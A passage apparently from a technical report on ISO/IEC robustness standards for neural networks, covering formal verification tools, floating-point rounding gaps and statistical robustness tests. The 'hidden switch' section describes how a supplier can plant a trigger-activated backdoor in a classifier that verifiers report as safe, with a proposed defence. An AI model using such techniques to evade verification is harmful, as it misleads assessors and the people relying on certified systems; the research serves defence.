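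The guarantee also differs in that it covers the majority vote over noisy copies of a picture, not the network's answer to the picture itself, so a supplier who certifies the vote must also deploy the vote. The 99.9% confidence applies to each picture separately, so in a test of 10,000 pictures, around ten certificates could be wrong.

Smoothing fits neither standard well, and neither contents list has a heading for it. Part 2 has no category for statements that hold at a stated level of confidence. The method also doesn't fit the division of labour that ISO/IEC propose in the draft of Part 3, because it uses statistics to obtain a guarantee around a single input. An assessor who uses smoothing should report the noise level, the number of copies, the confidence and the distance measure, and qualify any use of the word "proved".

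### The age of Part 2's methods

The methods in Part 2 include Fast-Lin and CROWN, both from 2018, and a transformer method from about 2020. Part 2 also mentions mixed-integer programming and SMT solvers. All of these approaches have successors in the competition, and α,β-CROWN still uses CROWN's linear bounds and, for smaller networks, mixed-integer programming.

The gains come from additions to CROWN, which chooses its straight lines by a fixed rule. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of these lines to make the final bound as tight as possible, and β-CROWN includes the results of branching in the same calculation. Later additions rule out impossible combinations of cases and extend branching to functions other than ReLU, which matters for transformers. The tool uses graphics cards to process many branches at once. NeuralSAT similarly combines the search strategy of SMT solvers with bounds from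 abstraction.

SuperSimple gives a rough idea of the difference this makes. It looks for counterexamples with a standard attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without branching. It produced 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN produced 1,982. The comparison is not quite fair, because the proposers of three image benchmarks had removed instances that CROWN-like methods could verify, and SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics card. When those three benchmarks are left out, SuperSimple still produced only about a third as many proofs as α,β-CROWN. But on a benchmark of malware classifiers it proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121, so a simple method can be enough for an easy problem.

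The lag is harmless for most of Part 2, because the rules for describing a domain, stating a criterion and comparing networks apply equally to a method from 2018 and one from 2026. If the standard had prescribed the best tool available when it was published, it would have been out of date before its first revision.

The lag matters when a reader treats the named methods as a shortlist. An assessor who used only CROWN would record many true properties as inconclusive and might reject a network that a current tool could certify. Conversely, the remark about all types of networks could lead a buyer to demand a proof for a system on which every current tool would time out. Before agreeing to such a requirement, both sides should look up the latest VNN-COMP results for the benchmark closest to their network in architecture, number of varying inputs and radius, and run a short trial on a sample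 of their own data.

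## Does a proof still hold for the deployed system?

The proofs described so far apply to a mathematical model that uses exact arithmetic. The deployed network runs on a chip that rounds the result of almost every operation, often to a lower precision than the developer used in testing. Because the model leaves out this rounding, it is not the complete model that ISO (2023) calls for in Part 2. The verification tool also rounds and can contain bugs, so even its conclusion about the model may be wrong.

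### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store a network's values as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits (about 16 in double precision and 7 in single precision). With exact numbers the order of addition makes no difference, but with rounding it does. In double precision,

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

The difference is much larger when big terms cancel each other out, as in an example from Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*:

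(10²⁰ + 2020) − 10²⁰ = 0
(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 2020 = 2020

Neighbouring double-precision numbers around 10²⁰ are more than 16,000 apart, so adding 2020 has no effect.

One layer of a network can add up thousands of terms, and a graphics card splits this work among many processors. The order of the additions therefore depends on the hardware and the software library, and can vary from one run to the next. Zombori and colleagues point out that parallel addition can have an exponential number of possible orders, and that a proof about the deployed network would have to cover all of them.

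Quantization, the conversion of a network to lower-precision numbers such as 8-bit integers, saves memory and energy but causes larger errors. The two-input network from the earlier examples answers "car" when y = h₁ − h₂ is positive. For the sample (1, 0.6) and a radius of 0.59, y is always at least 0.02, so the property holds. Suppose the deployed version rounds h₁ and h₂ to the nearest 0.1. At (1.59, 0.01), the exact values are h₁ = 1.59 + 0.01 = 1.60 and h₂ = 1.59 − 0.01 = 1.58. Both round to 1.6, so y is 0 and the network no longer answers "car". The property is therefore false for the deployed version, although the proof was correct for the original network.

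### Counterexamples inside a proved radius

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for such failures in two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and one for CIFAR-10. For each classifier, they took 32 pictures that MIPVerify, a complete tool based on mixed-integer programming, had proved stable. They then ran the networks with five convolution implementations from PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library.

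1. Darken the picture until MIPVerify can only just prove it stable.
2. Use the tool to find the altered version, within the radius, for which the correct label has the smallest lead.
3. Change this version at random by up to 0.0000002 per pixel value, without leaving the radius, until rounding errors flip the label.

The search found counterexamples in 82 of 320 cases.

| Implementation of convolution | MNIST, out of 32 | CIFAR-10, out of 32 |
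|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, and it failed in half of its cases. For a given dataset, the weights were the same in every row, so whether a proof held depended on the software library.

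These pictures are at the limit of what the tool can prove. The third step succeeded every time the remaining lead was below 0.00000083, and the largest lead it overcame was 0.00032. Errors of this size can't change the result for a picture whose label keeps a lead of a whole point throughout the radius. But an attacker who controls the camera's view, or the file sent to the network, may be able to choose a picture at the limit.

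### A hidden switch

Zombori and colleagues considered a supplier who designs a network to deceive the verifier. Their network contains an element that adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is a huge weight such as 10¹⁷. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1, while the solver inside MIPVerify adds the terms in a different order and gets 0. The element therefore works as a switch that can turn on in use but always appears off during verification. The researchers tested 8,500 variants of a small network with this element using three different solvers, and every run ended with a "proof" of a false property.

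They then built the switch into a published classifier for handwritten digits. When the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the switch turns on and the network shifts its answer to the next digit, so that a 3 becomes a 4. That pixel is black in every MNIST picture, so a radius of 0.1 always includes a change that triggers the switch. All of the test pictures are therefore vulnerable, but MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same figure as for the original network.

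A weight of 10¹⁷ is easy to spot, but a product of ordinary-looking weights spread over 20 or 50 layers can replace it. With that change, the attack still fooled all three solvers in more than 92% of the variants.

Zombori and colleagues also propose an easy defence, which is to change every weight at random by up to a billionth of its value. This left the classifier's accuracy at 98.11%. The two huge weights no longer cancel exactly, and the remainder is far larger than 1 in magnitude. About half the time the remainder is negative, which permanently disables the switch. In the other half, the switch still works but the tool can detect it, and in their trial it did for 98.3% of the test pictures. An assessor who uses this defence should approve the altered copy rather than the original. The defence addresses only this attack, and Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

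### Can a safety margin close the gap?

An obvious response is to prove the property with some margin. In the quantized network above, rounding to steps of 0.1 changes h₁ and h₂ by at most 0.05 each, so it changes y by at most 0.1. At a radius of 0.4, the exact y is at least 0.4, so the deployed y is at least 0.3 and the property still holds. This argument works because the margin exceeds a limit on the rounding error that holds for every input.

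Jia and Rinard object to margins without such a limit, such as claiming a radius of 0.09999 after proving 0.1. A network can amplify rounding errors, so no fixed margin is safe for all networks. They tested this on CROWN, whose loose bounds normally provide some protection. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digit pictures stable but none of the darkened ones, on which MIPVerify had gone wrong. They then built a network with an element that stays at zero in exact arithmetic but can become active through rounding. CROWN reported this network as robust, but they found counterexamples on all five implementations. Later layers could multiply the tiny error by ten million to make the scores look normal.

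Including rounding in the proof is more reliable. The tool rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and widens the bounds to allow for the network's own rounding. Some abstract interpretation tools already do this for straightforward implementations. Jia and Rinard warn that such a result depends on how the deployed network does its calculations. Switching to the Winograd method or a less precise chip can invalidate the result, so they recommend specifying which implementations a tool's results cover.

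For a proof to hold for the deployed system, its bounds must contain the result of every order of addition the system might use, not just the exact result. In the switch example, the exact sum is 1. A tool that cancels the two huge weights first can correctly compute 1 as both the lower and upper bound, but a chip that adds the terms in another order gets 0. Covering every possible order makes the bounds wider and the proof harder.

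The remaining option is to avoid rounding differences. Adding integers gives the same total in any order, as long as the total fits into the available memory. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate values to a grid coarse enough that a final rounding step removes any remaining error. The assessor must then verify the quantized network, which may be difficult. In the 2026 competition, no tool proved any property of the three binarized networks, which are an extreme case of quantization.

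How much the gap between exact and rounded arithmetic matters depends on who made the network and who chooses its inputs. If a developer trained the network in good faith and the proven margin is far larger than any plausible rounding error, failures like these are unlikely, although only a calculated bound on the rounding error rules them out. For a network from an untrusted supplier, a proof in exact arithmetic is weak evidence, because the supplier can design the network to exploit the gap.

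### Testing the verification tools

Competitions expose faulty tools when the tools' answers conflict. In the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the thirteen tools. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, and NeuralSAT had 94, about one for every 28 instances it solved. nnenum had 58, SuperSimple had 14, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one.

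The true number of errors could be higher because the organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance. They accept a "proved" result unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof earns full points if no tool finds one.

Rounding makes even counterexamples harder to check. In earlier years, the organisers allowed small violations of the property's limits, so one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers recomputed the output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that runs networks in the ONNX format. If the output missed the failure condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earned its points, but the organisers did not use the result to penalise tools that had reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues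 acknowledge that borderline cases could still give different results on another system. An assessor should therefore replay any counterexample on the deployed implementation before treating it as a real failure.

A benchmark with known answers can test a tool without relying on other tools. *SoundnessBench* (2024) contains 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. Its developers trained each network to answer wrongly at chosen points and correctly almost everywhere else, so that ordinary attack algorithms would not find the failures. The tool then has to start its proof procedure, which is the part under test. The 2025 competition included a version of the benchmark in which every property was false. According to Kaulen and colleagues, any "proved" answer probably indicated a fault in the tool.

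This method requires specially trained networks. A tool that passes has avoided only the planted errors and may still fail on layer types that the benchmark does not contain.

ACT's developers use a check that takes less computation. During verification, the tool runs the network on sample inputs and compares the values with the bounds it has computed. In the small network at a radius of 0.4, interval arithmetic limits h₂ to between 0 and 1.2, so the bound would be wrong if a permitted input produced an h₂ of 1.3. The check can find errors, but passing it doesn't prove that the bounds are correct.

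### Proof certificates

An outsider can check a counterexample but not a bare "proved". A proof certificate records the proof's steps so that a separate, simpler program can confirm them. For the small network at a radius of 0.4, the certificate could consist of the solver's two cases from the earlier example, x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂, with the formula and the lower limit for y in each.

The checker only needs to confirm that the two cases cover every input, that the formulas for y are right, and that the sums are correct. It doesn't need information about how the tool found the cases, and it can calculate with exact fractions, so a rounding error in the tool's search can't make a false proof pass the check.

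Certificates can be large. A branch-and-bound proof with a million branches needs about a million such entries, which the tool has to record and the checker has to process. A certificate also doesn't show that the property expresses what the engineer intended, that the file contains the network the company will deploy, or that the deployed network's arithmetic matches the model. A certificate for exact arithmetic would still not rule out Jia and Rinard's counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition, so its "proved" results currently come without them.

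### The deployment clauses and the tools

Clause 7.4 of Part 2 covers deployment. The draft of Part 3 (ISO, 2025) refers to that clause for details on changes of arithmetic and reordered calculations. It also recommends, but does not require, using statistical methods to check whether a change of arithmetic or software makes the network miss its thresholds. Any such assessment "shall" take into account, whenever applicable, the changed arithmetic of each operation and the reordering of numerical expressions.

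Statistical tests are good at detecting a general loss of accuracy after quantization but much less likely to find rare failures. None of the test pictures triggered Zombori and colleagues' switch, so the accuracy on those pictures did not change. A random sample would hardly ever contain a picture as close to the edge as Jia and Rinard's. If a safety argument relies on a proof, the developer should therefore repeat the proof on the converted network as well as run the tests.

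Neither contents list has a heading on the reliability of verification tools. The freely available clauses of Part 2 and the draft's life cycle clause don't require a qualified tool, a checked proof or a record of the tool's version. Aviation and the car industry have rules on tool reliability. Under DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, a tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. The companion document DO-330 describes five levels of qualification. A neural network verifier can't insert an error into the aircraft's software but could fail to detect one, so it falls into one of the two least demanding levels. The stricter of the two applies to the most critical software when the proof also replaces other checks.

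ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, rates a tool by whether its malfunction could introduce or miss a safety-related error, and by how likely someone is to notice the malfunction. The rating is one of three confidence levels. Only tools at the upper two levels need qualification, for example by testing the tool or evaluating how its makers developed it. The user also has to document the tool's version and configuration.

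Both sets of rules take into account whether anyone checks the tool's output, which is a practical argument for certificates. An independent checker could shift much of the burden of qualification from a large, frequently updated verifier to a much smaller program. Without one, an assessor who follows the robustness standards should at least record the tool's version and settings, the network file, and the number format and hardware of the deployed system, so that others can repeat the proof and tell when it no longer applies.

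## How do the statistical and empirical methods measure robustness?

A statistical test measures how a network performs on a sample of inputs. The tester can run the deployed version, so the result includes the effects of its rounding errors. In Part 1, ISO/IEC (2021) name four elements of such an assessment: test data, a setting of the model, one or more metrics, and a method for reaching a decision.

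The data must cover the conditions that matter for the application, and can come from recordings or simulation. According to ISO/IEC, there is no general way to determine whether a dataset is relevant, so the choice often depends on human judgement. The model's setting includes its numerical precision, so a network converted to 8-bit integers needs its own test.

The choice of metric can decide whether a network passes a robustness test. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 test pictures show a pedestrian. The network finds 18 of them in clear weather and 8 in fog, with no false alarms in either. Its accuracy falls from 99.8% to 98.8%, which would pass if the limit were a drop of 3 percentage points. But its recall, the share of real pedestrians it finds, falls from 90% to 40%. Balanced accuracy, which is also on Part 1's list, averages the recall over both classes and falls from 95% to 70%.

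Networks that estimate a number need other metrics, such as the root mean square error or the correlation between actual and predicted values. Part 1 describes the root mean square error as the standard deviation of the errors, which is true only if the errors average zero. If fog makes a network underestimate every distance by 2 metres, the standard deviation of the errors is zero and the correlation is perfect, but the root mean square error is 2 metres.

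Part 1's basic method is the contrastive measure, which compares the same metric on two sets of data:

drop = performance on reference data − performance on data with changed conditions.

If the drop is small enough, the assessor calls the system robust. The draft of Part 3 extends this to five families of methods. For three of them, the assessor compares the result with a threshold to reach a verdict. For the other two, separability metrics and curvature analysis, ISO recommends using the results only to compare networks with one another.

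| Family | Result | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Difference between two performance figures | Verdict |
| Targeted tests | Share of tests that fail | Verdict |
| Separability metrics | Estimate of the smallest change that alters the answer | Comparison |
| Statistical reliability engineering | Probability that a property is violated | Verdict |
| Curvature analysis | Curvature of the network's outputs | Comparison |

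### Performance drops

The performance-drop method is Part 1's contrastive measure with a fixed threshold. The draft cites no research paper for the method. It refers to other standards documents for suitable metrics, including a specification on classification performance that ISO/IEC (2022) have since marked for revision.

The draft's decision rule compares in-domain with out-of-domain data. This suits a test of Austrian German on a system built for Germany, but not all of the draft's examples. One example adds random noise to the inputs, which can easily occur within the intended domain. In that test, it makes more sense to compare data with and without the noise.

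A single drop also hides how the network behaves as conditions get worse. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) uses five levels of severity for each type of damage to a picture, such as noise. It then compares the network with AlexNet, an early image classifier, in two ways:

corruption error = ΣEₛ / ΣEₛ(AlexNet)
relative corruption error = Σ(Eₛ − E₀) / Σ(Eₛ(AlexNet) − E₀(AlexNet))

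Here Eₛ is the error rate at severity s, E₀ is the error rate on undamaged pictures, and the sums run over the five levels. Suppose network A's average error is 20% on undamaged pictures and 40% on damaged ones, network B's is 30% and 45%, and AlexNet's is 45% and 85%. A has the lower corruption error (0.47 against 0.53), but B has the lower relative error (0.38 against 0.50) because its error rises less when pictures are damaged. The draft's rule resembles the relative measure and would rank B higher, so a buyer should ask for both figures.

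*Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) plots the error against the amount of noise. Two networks with the same drop in performance at one noise level can have very different curves, for example if one fails suddenly just beyond that level. The paper also estimates a confidence interval for the error by repeated random sampling.

*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) argues that the quality of a robustness estimate also varies a lot with the perturbations in the benchmark. Networks that are robust to one kind of noise are often robust to similar kinds, so the results overlap. If nine of ten perturbations are kinds of noise and the tenth is fog, the average is a poor measure of robustness to fog.

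### Targeted tests

In a targeted test, the assessor changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output behaves as specified. For a motorway camera, a test could add light rain to a picture and require the label to stay the same. The result is the failure rate, the number of failed tests divided by the number of tests. Like metamorphic testing, targeted testing can work without correct labels for the inputs.

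The failure rate can reveal changes that don't show up in the performance drop. In the earlier example, fog spoiled fifty answers and corrected fifty others, so accuracy did not change. With 1,000 pictures, however, 10% of the stability tests would fail.

ISO's main source here is CheckList, a method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues published in 2020 for testing language software with automatic changes such as typing errors. For reachability, the draft cites a 2023 paper by Lee and Böhme on estimating the probability that a program reaches a particular state. ISO warns that sampling can miss some sequences that lead to failure. It therefore recommends statistical tests of reachability only when the network's output has few dimensions and the tester can run enough sequences.

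### Three kinds of dataset

The draft distinguishes three kinds of data, which suit different methods.

- A common dataset represents one domain, for example ordinary motorway pictures. The tester applies automatic changes to it.
- Instance-level contrastive data consist of pairs, such as the same road scene with and without fog. The two members of a pair should differ only in the condition under test.
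- Set-level contrastive data consist of two separate collections, such as 5,000 clear pictures and 2,000 foggy ones. They can come from different sources, but fog has to be the main difference between them.

Separate collections of clear and foggy pictures are easier to obtain, but they can easily mislead. Suppose a network recognises 98% of cars and 88% of lorries, whatever the weather. If the clear pictures show 90% cars and 10% lorries, it scores 97%. If the foggy pictures come from a freight route where half the vehicles are lorries, it scores 93%. The tester records a drop of 4 points that comes entirely from the different mix of vehicles.

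Pairs also give more precise results. Suppose a network gets 950 of 1,000 scenes right in clear weather and 920 of 1,000 in fog, a drop of 3 points. With two unrelated sets of pictures, the 95% margin of error for the drop is about 2.2 points. With pairs, if the network got 40 scenes right only in clear weather and 10 right only in fog, the margin is about 1.4 points. But a tester often has to create the fog with software, and then the result depends on how closely the simulated fog resembles real fog.

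ISO requires the organisation to document and justify how it designed its datasets and acquired the data, including the selection criteria and any tools it used. In both kinds of contrastive dataset, the "normal" data must represent the intended domain. ISO also recommends that the test data be independent in content from the training data, as far as reasonably practical. Splitting two frames filmed a second apart between the training and test sets would go against this recommendation.

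The draft's guidance on data also covers bootstrap resampling and cross-validation, in which the developer trains the network several times on different selections of data. In k-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the data into k parts, trains on all but one, tests on the remaining part, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. Low variation between rounds counts as a sign of robustness. But the procedure creates k different networks, so it assesses the training method more than the network the company deploys. It also cannot test conditions missing from the dataset, such as fog. ISO calls the result of cross-validation a rough estimate.

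### How many tests are enough?

If a network fails with probability p on each test and the tests are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 0.1%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

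Whether this is feasible depends on the kind of test. A computer that adds random noise to pictures and classifies 1,000 of them a second needs 50 minutes for three million. A person labeling three million new photographs at five seconds each would need more than 500 eight-hour days.

The tests also have to be independent. A tester who makes 30 foggy versions of each of 100 photographs has 3,000 pictures, but if the network fails on one version of a difficult photograph, it probably fails on the others too. The formula then gives a bound that is too low for photographs in general.

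ISO requires an evaluation of each part of the domain against its own threshold, which divides the data further. With 1,000 pictures spread evenly over 20 parts, each part has 50. Even if none of them fails, the bound for that part is still 5.8%.

### A measured rate just under the threshold

The organisation must set its threshold in advance, based on the task, the domain, the use case and its context, existing knowledge and good practice. The draft's rule for targeted tests then requires it to consider the system robust if the measured failure rate is below the threshold, but does not account for chance variation in that rate.

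Suppose the threshold is a 1% failure rate and a network fails 5 of 1,000 tests. The measured rate is 0.5%, so the network passes. But the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%, so the true rate could still be above the threshold. A network with a true failure rate of 1.1% would pass a 1,000-test assessment about one time in three.

Under this rule, a network that fails too often is also more likely to pass if the test is small. A network with a true failure rate of 3% has a 54% chance of completing 20 tests without a failure, and it would then pass with a measured rate of zero. With 1,000 tests, it would almost never pass.

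Part 1 avoids this problem, at least in principle, because it includes an appropriate statistical test in the decision. For a failure rate, the tester could require the 95% upper confidence bound to be below the threshold. With a 1% threshold, a network would need at least 299 tests if none fails. In 1,000 tests it could have at most 4 failures, so the network with 5 would narrowly miss the requirement.

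This stricter rule can fail good networks when the test is small. A network with a true failure rate of 0.5% would fail a test of 1,000 pictures more than half the time, but would almost always pass a test of 5,000. The rule therefore gives suppliers a reason to test more, while the draft's rule gives suppliers of weak networks a reason to test less.

An organisation can meet both requirements by planning the sample size and the threshold together. For evidence that the true failure rate is below 1%, it can specify 1,000 tests and require a measured rate lower than 0.5%. This allows up to 4 failures, the same number as the statistical test allows. Users of the published standard should check whether its final text still compares only the measured value with the threshold.

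### Reaching rare failures

Statistical reliability engineering estimates the probability that a property is violated. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and Teh, 2018; the draft cites the 2019 conference version) defines this probability under an input model, the distribution from which altered inputs are drawn. Finding a violation proves that the property is false, but if the search finds none, the result is only a statistical estimate.

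Multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure down into a series of more common events. It could be used, for example, on altered versions of one picture.

1. Give each version a danger score, such as the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one. The network fails once this reaches zero.
2. Draw 1,000 versions at random and keep the 100 with the highest danger scores. The lowest score among them becomes the first level.
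3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again. Move each copy by small random steps that respect the input model, and reject any step that takes it below the level.
4. Keep the 100 highest-scoring copies, raise the level accordingly, and repeat until the level reaches zero.

If reaching a failure takes six selections and a tenth of the versions survive each one, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 20 steps per copy, this takes 1,000 + 5 × 1,000 × 20 = 101,000 runs of the network. In the ideal case, where the copies spread out enough to behave like independent samples, the standard error is about 23% of the estimate. Plain random sampling would need about 18.5 million runs for the same precision.

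Multilevel splitting splits the samples by copying the promising ones. ISO's draft describes it as splitting the input space, which could suggest a grid of cells.

Splitting works well if the danger score rises gradually on the way to a failure. But a network might fail only when thirty particular pixels are all brighter than usual. If each pixel independently has an even chance of this, the probability of failure is about one in a billion, and if the score stays flat until the last pixel changes, it can't guide the search. The copies can also gather around one kind of failure and miss another.

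Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, use a related splitting method and turn the question into a hypothesis test. They call a network locally robust if its estimated probability of failure is below a critical level, and they derive guarantees that hold without a very large number of samples. The draft adopts the critical level, but its decision rule omits the error probabilities of a hypothesis test.

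Later work has tried to make the search more efficient. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) criticises earlier methods for treating the network as a black box. It estimates the probability of failure using the network's gradients, which show how the output changes with each input value. This requires access to the network's internal structure, which an outside assessor may not have.

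The result always depends on the input model. For the two-input network from the earlier examples, the sample (1, 0.6) keeps the label "car" as long as x₂ stays above zero, unless x₁ changes by an extreme amount. With normally distributed noise, the probability of failure is as follows.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 1 in a billion |
| 0.2 | 0.13% |
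| 0.3 | 2.3% |

A critical probability of one in a million therefore means little until the organisation has justified the noise level, for example with measurements from the real sensor. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) also estimates the probability that a random perturbation causes a misclassification, so its result likewise depends on how the tester draws the perturbations.

### Estimating the smallest harmful change

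Separability metrics estimate a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that changes a network's decision. The draft cites Pal, Sulam and Vidal for the link between separable data and robustness, and Xiong and Zhang's *SMART* (2022) for a method. Weng and colleagues had already used extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate such a bound in a 2018 conference paper that introduced a score called CLEVER. *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on automated robustness testing, lists their work.

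The calculation divides the correct label's lead by the steepest slope nearby. In the two-input network, "car" leads by 1.2 at the sample. If both inputs can change by up to ε, the lead falls by at most 2ε, so the label holds for any radius ε below 1.2/2 = 0.60. This is the exact limit that the formal methods found.

The steepest slope in a large network is unknown, so the assessor measures slopes at random points, records the maximum in each batch, and uses extreme value theory to estimate the largest slope from these maxima. The estimate can be wrong if the sample misses steep places. Suppose the small network's lead drops below zero and recovers within the narrow strip where x₂ lies between 0.300 and 0.302, so that the true limit is only about 0.30. If the assessor samples 500 points within a radius of 0.6, there is a 43% chance that none lies in the strip, and the estimated limit stays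 at 0.60. If a point does lie in the strip, the measured slope is around 700 and the estimated limit falls to about 0.002.

Ian Goodfellow made this objection in 2018 in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, arguing that an estimate of a lower bound is not itself a lower bound and that the score can be too high when a network gives misleading gradients. Weng and colleagues replied the same year, in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, with a version that replaces a gradient-hiding step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. This helps if the assessor knows which step to replace, but the score is still an estimate rather than a guaranteed lower bound.

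ISO is therefore right to advise using such scores only to compare networks, but comparisons have the same problem. In the example, an assessor who missed the strip would rank the flawed network equal to the original.

### Confidence as a sign of robustness

Under statistical reliability engineering, the draft also includes two measures of a network's uncertainty. Shannon entropy measures how widely a network spreads its probabilities over the labels:

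H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Probabilities of 60% for "car" and 40% for "airplane" give an entropy of 0.97 bits, while 98% and 2% give 0.14 bits. ISO treats low entropy across all predictions as a sign of greater robustness and cites a 2020 paper by Zhou on entropy and AI uncertainty.

The inference is weak because a network can assign a high probability to the wrong label. Adversarial examples often cause this, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy demonstrated in 2014. A developer can also lower the entropy without changing the network's stability. In the two-label case, multiplying all the final scores by ten raises a 60% probability to about 98%, but the order of the labels stays the same for every input.

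Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, runs the same input through the network many times and switches off a random selection of its elements in each run. The draft treats a low variance in the answers as a sign of robustness. But the variance measures the effect of removing parts of the network, not of changing the input. For example, the small network h₁ − h₂ and the simpler network ReLU(2x₂) both keep the label "car" up to a radius of 0.60 around the sample. If each hidden element has an even chance of being switched off, and the remaining values are doubled to compensate, the variance is 2.72 for the first network and 1.44 for the second.

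Researchers also disagree about how well dropout measures uncertainty. Osband objected in 2016 that the variance depends on the dropout rate and need not shrink as the training data increase. Gal, Hron and Kendall responded in 2017 with a version that learns the rate from the data. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods and found that the uncertainty estimates, including those from dropout, became less reliable as the test data differed more from the training data. Estimates from groups of separately trained networks remained the most reliable.

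Both measures can still be useful as alarms. The draft allows an organisation to achieve robustness by handing control to a human operator when the system detects unfamiliar conditions. High entropy or variance could trigger this handover, and the assessor can test how often the alarm catches an error and how often it is false. These tests produce a failure rate that fits the draft's decision rules. An entropy value alone, such as 0.14 bits, does not fit them because it is not a probability of violating a property, and ISO gives no way to convert it into one.

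### Curvature analysis

Curvature analysis relies on the manifold assumption, which is that real data lie close to a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible inputs. For example, a 100-by-100 colour picture has 30,000 values, but real photographs vary in far fewer ways. The draft cites a 2024 method by Sekmen and Bilgin that uses the surfaces formed by the training data and by the network's outputs. According to ISO, a simpler output surface, such as one with lower curvature, indicates a more robust network.

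Low curvature alone does not show that a network is robust. A linear function has no curvature, but it can be very steep, as in the first car example, where 30,000 small effects added up and changed the label. A network that gives every picture the same score also has no curvature, but it is useless. The draft recommends curvature only for comparing networks, and the comparison should also include their accuracy and a direct test of stability.

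### Field trials, after-the-fact testing and benchmarks

Part 1's empirical methods may not be reproducible because they include subjective assessment. According to ISO/IEC, evaluators can still analyse the resulting data with statistical methods.

A field trial tests a new system in the real situations it is meant for, possibly with a limited group of users. Part 1 defines the situation to include how people use the system, which a dataset of inputs normally leaves out. Part 1's bibliography, reproduced in the Russian edition, *ГОСТ Р 70462.1-2022/ISO/IEC TR 24029-1-2021* (2022), includes trials of automated border control at Stansted Airport, a telephone service for rail travellers and advice on spraying Irish wheat.

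It also includes a study by Beede and colleagues (2020) of clinics in Thailand where nurses used a neural network to detect diabetic eye disease. The system rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too low in quality, partly because nurses had to take them in poorly lit rooms. Patients whose photographs were rejected could face another journey to see a specialist. A test on good photographs would not have revealed these problems. A second trial might find a different rejection rate, since lighting, staff and patients vary between clinics.

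A posteriori testing judges outputs after the system has produced them. This suits tasks with no single right answer, such as translation, which several works in Part 1's bibliography cover. People can disagree about the quality of the same output, but an assessor can measure the disagreement with Cohen's kappa, one of the statistics in Part 1:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two experts watch 100 recordings of a robot. Both call its behaviour satisfactory in 85 cases and unsatisfactory in 5, and they disagree about the other 10. They agree 90% of the time, but since each approves 90 recordings, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore only 0.44, so reporting just the 90% makes the judgement look more reliable than it is.

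Benchmarking compares several networks on the same task. It is classed as an empirical method, though its scores should be as reproducible as any other statistical measurement. The judgement it requires lies more in choosing the data, metrics and ranking rules than in scoring. In a 2018 study listed in Part 1's bibliography, Maier-Hein and colleagues examined competitions in medical image analysis and found that an algorithm's rank often changed with the test data, the ranking scheme or the people who had marked the correct answers. A supplier whose network comes first should therefore also publish its scores on each part of the benchmark, so that a buyer can check whether it still leads under the conditions that matter to them.

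## How do the standards treat attacks, natural disturbances and changes in the data?

How often a network fails depends on how its inputs change and on who or what changes them. A car camera that reads speed-limit signs can illustrate three situations.

Suppose one in 10,000 possible small stickers on a speed-limit sign makes a camera read "30" as "80". A sticker chosen at random has a 0.01% chance of causing that error, but an attacker who can find a harmful sticker will use it every time. The assessor therefore has to search for the worst case rather than average over all stickers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US standards institute NIST, describes a real attack of this kind, in which researchers used black and white stickers to fool a road-sign classifier.

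No attacker chooses when fog occurs, so its frequency matters. If the camera misreads 2% of signs in clear weather and 10% in fog, and 5% of driving takes place in fog, it misreads 2.4% overall.

The third situation is a move to another country. If 20% of driving there takes place in fog, the overall error rate rises to 3.6%, even though the camera performs as before in each kind of weather. The signs may also look different. Swedish speed-limit signs, for example, have a yellow background instead of the white used in Germany. If the test data contain no yellow signs, reweighting the old results cannot predict the error rate on them.

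### How the documents sort the three situations

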